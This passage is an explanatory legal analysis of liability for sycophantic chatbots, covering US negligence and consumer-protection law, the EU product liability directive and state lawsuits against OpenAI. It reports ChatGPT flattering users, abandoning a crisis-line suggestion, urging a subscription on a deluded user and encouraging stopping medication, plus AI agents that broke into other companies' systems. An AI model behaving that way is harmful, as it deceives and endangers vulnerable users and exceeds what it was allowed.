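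Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody has published the real figures. The formula still helps identify the evidence that matters, such as how often earlier updates had gone wrong and what a delay would have cost. Other companies' failure to test would not give OpenAI a complete defense, because a whole industry can be careless. Hand held this about tugboats without radios in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

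California doesn't let plaintiffs use improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, though it does allow this under strict liability. A person injured in March 2025 therefore could not prove negligence by showing that OpenAI later began to measure sycophancy, although the court might admit that evidence if OpenAI claimed that measuring it had been impossible.

### Can a warning make a sycophantic model safe?

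A manufacturer must take reasonable care to warn users of a danger it knows or should know about, if it has no reason to think they will recognise it. Users can easily miss the danger of flattery, because a model that praises a bad plan sounds helpful. The duty can apply even when nothing is wrong with the design. In *Hasson v. Ford* (1977), a jury found that a car had no defect when Ford sold it but also found Ford negligent. The California Supreme Court saw no contradiction, since the jurors could have meant that Ford had failed to warn.

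The duty can continue after release. Under section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller may have to warn if it learns of a substantial risk, can identify and reach the people in danger, and has reason to think they are unaware of it. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort. A car maker may struggle to find people who bought its cars second-hand, but an AI company can show users a message when they next log in. That message could matter even after the company restores an older model to make later conversations safer, because some users may already have quit a job or stopped taking medicine on the chatbot's advice.

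However, a warning may not work against a behaviour that wins people's trust. According to her mother's complaint, Alice Carrier knew that ChatGPT was not sentient but felt that the connection was real, so she would have learned nothing new from a notice that she was talking to a machine. ChatGPT suggested that she call a crisis line, but when she objected, it dropped the suggestion and wrote that calling one "can feel downright dangerous". If that account is right, the model's tendency to agree with her undid its own warning.

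In a similar case involving a drug, *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a manufacturer that had promoted the drug so heavily that doctors could discount its printed warnings. The *Restatement* also generally requires a safer design, instead of a warning, when the maker can reasonably remove the danger and a warning would leave much of it in place. A warning about sycophancy is probably most useful to people who do not yet trust the chatbot, such as a parent or a company choosing a model.

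### What *Gilead* decided

Gilead Sciences sold TDF, an HIV drug that could damage the kidneys and bones. It also tested a related compound, TAF, in a two-week trial of 20 people. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval for it in 2015. Patients who had taken TDF claimed that Gilead knew TAF was safer and held it back to protect its sales, which Gilead denied. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective but argued that Gilead had been negligent in taking so long to offer something better.

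The California Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2026, holding that a drug company owes no duty of care to users of a non-defective drug when it decides whether and when to sell a supposedly safer one. The court found the connection between the delay and the injuries too uncertain, because TAF still needed successful large trials, federal approval and doctors willing to prescribe it. The court also feared that companies would avoid studying backup drugs if promising early results could later become evidence against them. Justice Kelli Evans dissented, calling the result "sweeping immunity" for the industry. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* notes that the reasoning depends heavily on TAF being untested and unapproved at the time.

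The court did not decide whether every negligence claim against a manufacturer requires a defective product, but Groban expressed "significant doubts" about claims without one. Guerrero would have required a defect in every such case. Justice Leondra Kruger, joined by two others, wrote that existing precedent requires one in negligence claims over consumer injuries. Four of the seven judges would therefore require a defect at least when a consumer is injured, so a plaintiff who proves that OpenAI trained a model carelessly, but not that the model was defective, would be taking a considerable risk.

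*Gilead* also weakens the argument that a developer should have released a safer model sooner. Someone injured by GPT-4o in June 2025 would struggle to sue on the ground that OpenAI did not release GPT-5, with its sycophancy penalty, until August. The court left the question open for other industries, but it worried that companies such as car makers could face claims for not introducing automatic braking earlier.

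The decision is much less of an obstacle to a claim that GPT-4o itself was badly designed. Groban wrote that plaintiffs can still try to prove negligent design by pointing to an alternative whose benefits outweighed the burden of adopting it. For the April update, the obvious alternative was the version already in use. OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to keep it, and users would have received it automatically. A new training method that researchers had tried only on small models would be closer to TAF.

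*Gilead* also makes it riskier for OpenAI to claim that ChatGPT is a service. If a court agrees that it is one, strict liability no longer applies, but OpenAI may also lose the argument that the plaintiff has to prove a defect, because that requirement comes from product cases. The plaintiff could then rely on the ordinary duty of care, much as the social media plaintiffs did after Kuhl rejected their strict liability claims.

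### Can a developer blame the AI?

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that created the section, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Its example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline told a tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger $812.02.

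Industry groups objected that the bill might also exclude legitimate evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators clarified the point in September 2025 (California Legislature, *AB 316*). The final text allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

The plaintiff therefore still has to prove every part of a negligence claim. OpenAI could not argue that GPT-4o started flattering people of its own accord, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted how several apparently harmless changes would combine to weaken the model's main reward signal. The statute permits the second argument because it concerns foreseeability, though a jury may find the two arguments hard to tell apart. A plaintiff can reply that developers know training has unpredictable results and so have good reason to test the finished model.

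### Who is liable when another company uses the model?

When a deployer builds its product on another company's model, either company or both may be at fault. The component-supplier rule that Conway applied to Google in *Garcia* protects the maker of a sound part that someone else uses badly. A developer would have a good defence if the deployer had instructed the model to agree with everything users said, but a weaker one if the model already did so when the deployer received it.

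The developer might also argue that it warned the deployer and relied on the deployer to warn users. The California Supreme Court recognised this defence in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), which concerned asbestos sold to a pipe manufacturer. To use the defence, a supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a buyer that knows, or should know, of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn users. A deployer may know that chatbots tend to flatter people without knowing how often this model gives in to users in a long conversation, so the developer would probably have to share its test results on that behaviour.

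Even a well-informed deployer usually cannot see the reward signals or undo their effects, though it can add instructions, filter the replies or choose another model. It still has its own duties. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, compare companies that use AI agents to employers, who must take reasonable care in selecting and supervising staff. They add that sycophancy and deception, which models can acquire in training, make supervision harder.

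VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers would remain liable for how they used AI. The protection would not cover non-professional use, so it would not help OpenAI in most of the ChatGPT cases.

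Fine-tuning by a second company makes it harder to divide responsibility, because that company also changes the model. The EU has rules on modified products, but a US court would have to determine which company's training caused the harm. The best evidence would come from running the same sycophancy test on the model before and after the fine-tuning. If the model gave in to users equally often both times, the original developer's training would be the more likely cause.

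If the developer and the deployer were both negligent, a California jury would divide the fault between them. Either company may have to pay all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain or the loss of a relative's companionship. Suppose a family wins $1 million for economic losses and $4 million for non-economic losses, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the deployer. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer pays $3.8 million and the family never receives the other $1.2 million.

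Companies can shift these costs between themselves through an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. An injured person can still sue the developer, but the deployer may end up paying. Gabison and Xian suggest that contracts may be the best way to divide risks that developers cannot predict, once the law has settled who is liable. That makes sense for an unusual use of the model, but less sense for a fault in its training, which the company bearing the cost cannot correct. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model bill that would void contracts requiring others to indemnify the developers of the most advanced models.

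The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot withdraw the copies people already have and may not know whom to warn. Deployers can retrain the model, but they cannot tell from the weights alone what data and reward signals shaped it. The developer therefore has more reason to test before release, when it can still correct every copy. The institute's bill would make the developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version for five years, but it would not cover a flattering chatbot that injured one user.

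Two other federal proposals concern people who are neither developers nor users. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help such people bring claims against developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This liability could help Doe more than the families of people who used ChatGPT themselves, but it could also complicate her case. OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-4o sycophantic, but Doe blames instructions that OpenAI wrote deliberately, and emphasising them would make the model's behaviour look less unintended.

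### Can negligence law judge AI engineering?

Scholars disagree about whether courts can decide what reasonable care means for AI. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that the autonomy of AI systems obscures the foresight and intent that courts look for. They propose examining the system, treating its safety features as a proxy for its makers' care, and mapping causes to divide blame among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. This could help when an AI agent takes a long series of actions that no person chose. It seems less necessary for training, because people choose the reward signals, read the test results and approve the release, and usually leave records. Safety features are also an imperfect measure of care, since a careful company can be unlucky.

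Gabison and Xian think a negligence standard may suit AI agents better as they become more autonomous and more like service providers. But they also describe an economic argument for strict liability, which is that the provider of an AI system may be able to prevent harm more cheaply than its users.

LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a stronger argument for strict liability in a commentary on catastrophic risk. Under negligence, developers pay only when someone can prove that their precautions were inadequate, so they will concentrate on precautions that outsiders can check, whereas strict liability makes them pay for all the harm they cause and so gives them a reason to look for better precautions. Relying on what outsiders can check is a serious weakness of negligence as a way to govern training, because outsiders often do not know what else a developer could have tried. The usual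 objection is that strict liability discourages innovation. LawAI replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

The *Gilead* majority thought negligence "poorly suited" to judging early research decisions, but it did not doubt that juries could decide ordinary negligent design claims involving complex science. Some training decisions, such as which untested method to pursue, resemble Gilead's decision about TAF. Releasing the April update was much more like an ordinary decision about whether a product is ready to sell, and a jury could judge it without deciding how OpenAI should conduct its research.

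## What changes under the EU's new product liability law?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes a developer strictly liable when its defective AI software injures someone. A claimant doesn't have to argue that a chatbot is a product. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and in some cases they must presume that the software was defective or that the defect caused the injury. However, the directive comes too late for people harmed by GPT-4o. Liability also depends on whether the finished model is defective, so a developer could lose a case without anyone establishing what went wrong in training.

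### Which products does it cover?

The European Parliament and Council's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it.

A 1985 directive still governs products released before the new law's start date. It also imposes strict liability, but it has no equivalent rules on disclosure and presumptions, and Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that people disputed whether it covered software. OpenAI released GPT-4o before the start date and planned to retire it before then too, so a European injured by it would have to rely on the 1985 directive or on national negligence law.

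An update can bring an older model under the new law, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. A 2027 update that made a 2026 chatbot much more sycophantic could qualify. The company might reply that its risk assessment had foreseen changes in the chatbot's manner. If that were true, the old law would probably still apply.

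EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. A directive binds governments, so a person in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot enforce it against a company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can.

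### When is a chatbot defective?

The directive defines software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. This rules out, under EU law, the argument OpenAI is making in California that ChatGPT is a service. But the European Parliament and Council also wrote that information, such as media files and e-books, is not a product, so a developer may argue that the claim is about information rather than software.

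A 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice supports that argument. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not a characteristic of the printed paper. But a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users is a characteristic of the software. European claimants therefore have the same reason as American ones to describe the defect as a tendency of the chatbot rather than a particular statement.

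Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for certain kinds of harm. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". This means a certified condition that affects the person's general health and could need treatment. A psychotic episode would usually qualify, but embarrassment at having believed a chatbot's flattery would not. Purely financial losses are also excluded, so someone who invested their savings because a chatbot praised the idea would need another legal basis for a claim. Someone who became ill could claim the income they lost as a result.

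A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles California's consumer-expectations test, and the claimant does not have to propose a safer design. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the needs of the intended users and any foreseeable use, which covers the predictable behaviour of children. A warning cannot make a defective product safe. A recall or similar safety measure is relevant but does not create a presumption of defect, so a rollback like OpenAI's would help a claimant but would not decide the case. The release of a better model does not by itself prove that the previous one was defective.

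Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. This factor fits a system that retrains itself continuously better than GPT-4o, which changed when OpenAI released a new version. But a recital in the directive's explanatory introduction states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which discussed the directive while it was still a proposal, raised the possibility that a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning would be beyond its manufacturer's control. The recital makes that reading hard to defend and weakens the excuse that nobody could predict how several reward signals would combine.

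### Who is liable for a component or a fine-tuned model?

If a deployer builds a defective model into its own product, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the deployer or the model's developer. In the earlier example of a bankrupt deployer, the developer would owe the whole $5 million under these rules rather than $3.8 million, if national law compensates the non-economic losses. The companies can divide the cost between themselves afterwards, but no contract can reduce what they owe the injured person. When the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too.

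The developer has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the design of the deployer's product. This defence would apply if the deployer told a sound model to agree with everything its users said, but not if the deployer simply passed on a model that was already sycophantic.

A company that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and supplies it to others becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Fine-tuning that changed how a model responds to people in distress could count as a substantial modification. The company can avoid liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This is fairly easy for someone who replaces the brakes on a used car, but fine-tuning can alter parameters throughout a model, so the company would probably have to compare the model's behaviour before and after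 fine-tuning.

Under the directive, the original developer keeps control if it authorises a modification or can still supply updates. A developer that runs a fine-tuning service on its own computers therefore probably remains responsible alongside its customer. A developer that publishes a model's weights has a better argument that later changes were outside its control. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product takes on the liability.

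A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. This defence is not available when the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer could therefore be liable for releasing a sycophantic update, or for leaving a model in use after learning that it needed a correction.

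### How would a claimant prove the case?

Suppose a company launches a chatbot in January 2027. In March it releases an update trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Anna, who lives in Munich, takes lithium for bipolar disorder but has come to think she no longer needs it. For two weeks the updated chatbot agrees with her. She stops taking the drug, has a manic episode and spends a month in hospital. The company then withdraws the update.

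Anna has to prove her injury, which she can do with her hospital records. To obtain the company's evidence, she needs only enough facts to make her claim plausible. Her conversations, the dates of her illness and the company's decision to withdraw the update would probably be enough. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its sycophancy scores for both versions, complaints from other users and records of the new reward signal. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents, and can require the company to make technical evidence easy to understand.

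Disclosure can include a new document that the company compiles from evidence it already has, such as a table of test results for every version. It does not clearly cover new experiments, so Anna probably could not make the company retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal. She might not need that experiment, because the directive requires a link between the defect and her injury, not between the training and the defect.

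If the evidence shows that the update often encouraged people to stop taking prescribed medicine, Anna could prove the defect directly. Otherwise she could rely on a presumption.

| What the court presumes | What triggers it | Would it help Anna? |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Yes, if the company withholds its test results |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Only if such a rule applies, perhaps under the EU AI Act |
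| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Probably not, since agreement can look like ordinary conversation |
| Causation | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Possibly, if there are similar cases |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely | Yes, if she can show what is likely |

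Anna's case is easier than many because doctors already know that stopping lithium can lead to a relapse. Her main difficulty is showing that the chatbot influenced her decision. Someone who developed a delusion during long conversations would have more trouble showing that the illness was a kind of harm typical of a sycophantic model.

The last presumption in the table applies even if the company has disclosed everything it should. The European Parliament and Council gave two examples of what can make proof excessively difficult: the complexity of machine learning, and a causal link that the claimant could establish only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Anna has to argue that proof is too difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the model works. She also has to show that what she wants the court to presume is likely. Outside researchers might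 have helped by testing the update, but they can no longer use it, so much may depend on what the company kept.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that Anna had stopped taking lithium before the conversations began, or that she never read the replies she complains of. Evidence that the January version would have given her the same answers would help less, because it suggests that version was defective too. The court may reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, but not because someone else, such as a friend, also encouraged her.

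### Could a developer argue that nobody knew?

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a developer cannot use its own ignorance as a defence. The relevant time can include the whole period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. For a chatbot that the developer can update, that period may last until the developer withdraws the model, so research published after the launch could count against the developer.

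Published research makes this defence very weak for ordinary sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues documented the behaviour in 2023, and OpenAI described its own failed update in May 2025. The defence has the same problem if a developer describes the defect more narrowly, as a model that passes standard tests but encourages dangerous behaviour in a few vulnerable users, because Williams and colleagues produced and detected that pattern in simulations in 2024. Blank and colleagues found that tests of the finished model can reveal sycophancy even when the training data looks harmless, so the developer also can't rely on not knowing which part of its training was responsible.

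The defence might still succeed for a new kind of harm that no available test could have revealed, but the directive lets countries limit or exclude it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It also included a presumption of causation. To rely on it, according to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, a claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a relevant law, that its negligence was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and that the output caused the damage. The presumption could have helped someone who blamed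 careless training, since it is hard for an outsider to prove how training influenced a model's output. But cep, a think tank, pointed out that the proposal did not cover cases where an AI system had merely provided information for a decision. Developers might have used that exclusion in chatbot cases. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive, including those for purely financial losses, therefore depend mainly on national law.

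### Do the presumptions go too far?

Business groups think the directive gives claimants too much help. Before the directive was adopted, BusinessEurope argued in *Product liability and AI liability directives* for narrowing the kinds of defect that could trigger a presumption, and for limiting strict liability for AI software to high-risk AI. In another submission, it defended the traditional rule that claimants must prove their case. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) raised a related concern about disclosure and called for preserving procedural fairness in their *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

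A simple calculation supports their objection. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that a model was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the injury. The chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If a court presumed both because each was likely, the company would have to pay unless it rebutted one, even though the whole claim was more likely wrong than right. The best reply is that the company usually has much better evidence than the claimant. It can test the model and search its records, and if it still cannot rebut either presumption, it is fairer for the company to bear the remaining uncertainty.

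Others think claimants need more help. PEOPIL (2024), a group of personal injury lawyers, considered liability rules that would go beyond the revised directive, including strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* predicts that defects in complex, adaptive systems will remain difficult to prove. To use the presumption for difficult cases, a claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. The presumption may therefore add little in countries such as Ireland, where courts already decide civil claims on what is more likely than not. It should make more difference in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true. Finland and Sweden have proposed lowering how difficult proof must be before the presumption applies, but Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

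The dispute continued in the European Parliament in October 2026, where Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer must pay for the damage. The new directive already applies that principle to defective AI that injures people. Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development, but under the directive a developer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the model on the market or put it into service.

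## Can consumer protection law reach a training method?

Consumer protection law can reach a training method, mainly through its ban on unfair practices. But the states suing OpenAI rely more on the ban on deception, which concerns what a company tells its customers. A company that loses a deception case can often comply by changing its statements without changing how it trains its models.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the states have similar laws. A state suing under such a law usually does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product. Florida's statute, for example, covers any "good or service". OpenAI can still raise its speech and immunity defences.

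### When is a chatbot deceptive?

Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) test, a company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter that affects their choices. The company does not have to intend to mislead anyone.

Georgetown Law compares OpenAI's April 2025 update with the company's public commitments. The Model Spec included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", and OpenAI had promised "rigorous measurement" of risks. The promise is more useful to a state because it describes OpenAI's own conduct, and OpenAI has admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy. The instruction sets a goal for the model, and few customers have read it. But the promise does not mention sycophancy, and courts often treat a company's vague praise of its own standards as "puffery" that no reasonable customer relies on.

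Suppose a company advertises that it tests every update for sycophancy but runs no such tests. It could comply with a ruling against it by starting the tests or by withdrawing the advertisement. Either would stop misleading customers, but only the tests might lead to a safer model. Similarly, a company can correct a failure to warn by adding an on-screen notice, without making the model safer.

Deception law has more influence over training when a company has made a specific promise about it. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was refining its "core training techniques" to steer the model away from sycophancy. Georgetown Law wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of these changes and had not arranged independent verification. If a state found that OpenAI had not made the changes, the state could sue over a false statement about training itself.

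A chatbot's replies can also be deceptive. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely represents ChatGPT as having human characteristics through its use of "I" and emotional language. It also describes how ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that he needed a paid subscription to develop his supposed mathematical discovery further, and he upgraded immediately. This resembles an ordinary false sales claim, because a misleading statement led a customer to spend money. To correct it, OpenAI would have to change the model, its instructions or a filter on its replies, rather than edit an advertisement.

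This argument covers only some sycophantic replies. It is strongest when the chatbot misleads people about itself or about something OpenAI sells. It is weaker when the chatbot praises a bad poem, because a court may not regard the praise as a claim OpenAI made to a customer.

### Could it be unfair to reward approval?

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test concerns what the company does, so describing the practice better is not necessarily a defence.

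A state could describe the practice as training a chatbot on users' approval and releasing it without checking whether it agrees with users when doing so is dangerous. The injury could include psychosis, suicide or money wasted on a delusion. The FTC can count a small loss as substantial if many people suffer it. Because the law covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, a state could rely on experiments and OpenAI's internal tests as well as cases of people who have already been hurt.

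Consumers can reasonably avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and some way to prevent it. OpenAI could point out that people can choose another chatbot or tell ChatGPT to be more critical. But users cannot see the reward signals and often do not recognise flattery. OpenAI's argument would probably be strongest for people who had read about the April episode, and weakest for children and people losing touch with reality.

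It is harder for a state to show that the benefits don't outweigh the harm. As in a design-defect case, a court should compare ChatGPT with and without the reward signal. But the state has to prove all three parts of the unfairness test, whereas *Barker* can require a manufacturer to justify its design. A state would therefore need evidence that OpenAI could have reduced the danger without losing most of what it learned from the ratings about real mistakes.

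Courts have applied the unfairness test to software. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters wrote the bad cheques, but the Ninth Circuit held that the company's own practice was unfair because its system had made the fraud easy. OpenAI could reply that an encouraging chatbot, unlike a false cheque, often has a legitimate use.

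The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid is a closer parallel to careless training. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff followed or confronted innocent customers. The FTC alleged that using the technology without reasonable safeguards, including accuracy tests, was unfair. That resembles releasing a chatbot update without a sycophancy test. However, Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the argument, and the company was using the technology rather than training it.

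### What did the attorneys general demand?

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to 13 AI companies about sycophantic and "delusional" chatbots. They blamed training directly, writing that RLHF "is known to encourage" answers that match users' beliefs instead of the truth, and citing Sharma and colleagues. They added that giving RLHF too much influence, for example by rewarding thumbs-up ratings, can make a model more sycophantic than its developer intended.

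The letter's claim about RLHF is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's account of the April update, but it is too simple as a general description because RLHF can also reduce sycophancy. A state that relied on the claim in court would have to show what happened in the particular model.

The attorneys general classify sycophancy as a "dark pattern", a design that subverts or impairs people's ability to make their own choices. The accusation usually concerns practices like making a subscription hard to cancel. The label helps the states because it presents sycophancy as a commercial technique rather than an opinion. It fits less well if the developer was trying to avoid sycophancy, as OpenAI's Model Spec suggests it was. The letter also defines a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, which would cover an ordinary mistake about a date.

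Several of its 16 demands concern training or the decisions around it:

- Companies should train the people who provide human feedback to follow a policy on sycophantic and delusional answers.
- They should test models for these answers before release and publish the results.
- They should keep decisions about model safety separate from efforts to increase revenue.
- When they find a problem, they should publish the specific changes they make to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations.

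The letter's other demands include independent audits, recalls of models that companies cannot make safe, and direct notice to users who may have received harmful answers. They do not include ending preference-based fine-tuning or limiting the weight of any reward signal. Training raters, as the letter demands, would not have changed the April update much either, because ChatGPT's users supplied the thumbs-up ratings.

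The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) says that companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes requested in the coalition's letter. Companies could refuse because the letter was not a court order, but it could still matter in a later case. Under Florida's statute, a company commits a wilful violation if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida's attorney general signed the letter, so the state can argue that OpenAI had received a clear warning by December 2025, about two months before the date OpenAI set for retiring GPT-4o.

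The letter is also relevant to deployers. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, advised its clients that a company using someone else's chatbot may be liable as the business that consumers deal with. It recommended checking how the supplier monitors its product and fixes problems. As part of that check, a deployer could ask for the results of sycophancy tests, even if the developer would not reveal how it trained the model.

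### Florida's lawsuit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman. It brought four of its ten claims under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

| Claim under Florida's act | Main conduct alleged | Could it reach training? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair practices | Releasing a dangerous product without adequate safety testing; features that promote compulsive use | Yes, if the state identifies a training practice and proves that it is unfair |
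| Unconscionable practices | Much of the same conduct, with take-it-or-leave-it terms | Probably not, because the claim depends partly on the contract |
| Deception | False claims about safety, reliability and testing | Usually only through what OpenAI says about it |
| Unfair collection of children's data | Using data from children under 13 without proper notice or parental consent | Yes, if OpenAI trained a model on that data |

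The other six claims are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida states in the complaint that it relies only on state law, which may help it keep the case out of federal court.

Florida calls sycophancy a "design feature" that OpenAI introduced in 2025 to keep people talking, regardless of truth or safety. It argues that longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and encourage people to buy expensive subscriptions. As evidence, it cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio does not show that the answers were wrong, because "yes" is the correct answer to many questions.

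Florida alleges more than it needs to when it claims that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose. It could accept OpenAI's account that the April flattery was unintended and still argue that releasing the model without testing for the danger was unfair. Intent would matter more to the state's requests for punitive damages and its attempt to hold Altman personally responsible.

Florida also leaves out the evidence that would most directly connect its unfairness claim to training. It mentions that people helped train ChatGPT through supervised and reinforcement learning and quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but it does not mention the thumbs-up signal, the weakening of the main reward signal or the missing sycophancy test. Its list of unfair practices does not name sycophancy, though a court could count it among the features that promote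 compulsive use.

Florida is suing OpenAI for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and orders requiring the company to stop the allegedly unlawful practices, obtain parental consent for children's data and disclose ChatGPT's risks. It does not ask OpenAI to retrain or delete a model. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* quotes the attorney general, James Uthmeier, as saying that OpenAI should pay and change "the program to ensure there are parental controls". Parental controls could protect a teenager whose parents use them, but the model would be just as likely to agree with an adult in a crisis.

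OpenAI did not answer these arguments in its first public response. According to News From The States, the company told NPR that minors need significant protection and that it had put "industry leading protections and policies" in place.

### The eight state suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Five of them had signed the December letter. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states have the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. With Florida's case, nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims, and they could reach different answers.

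The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, arguing that it claimed, especially to parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They say OpenAI put up a façade of safety, and cite its former nonprofit structure, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and its app's age ratings. The Arizona Attorney General's announcement is titled *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

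According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite sycophancy, along with ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion, as supporting evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and dependence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises the states' argument that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable, users came to trust it, and the company then abused that trust. A court that accepted this argument could treat the training as part of an unfair practice, but it could also decide the case on the safety claims without examining how OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable.

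The states also object to AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Iowa has a separate claim over how OpenAI tested such agents, so at least one claim concerns development rather than marketing. The Iowa Attorney General had also led a group of 15 states that told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could run them in a controlled way. That demand is a useful precedent for one about training because it concerned what a developer does before release. However, hacking immediately harms another company, while the danger from a reward signal may only become clear when people use the finished model.

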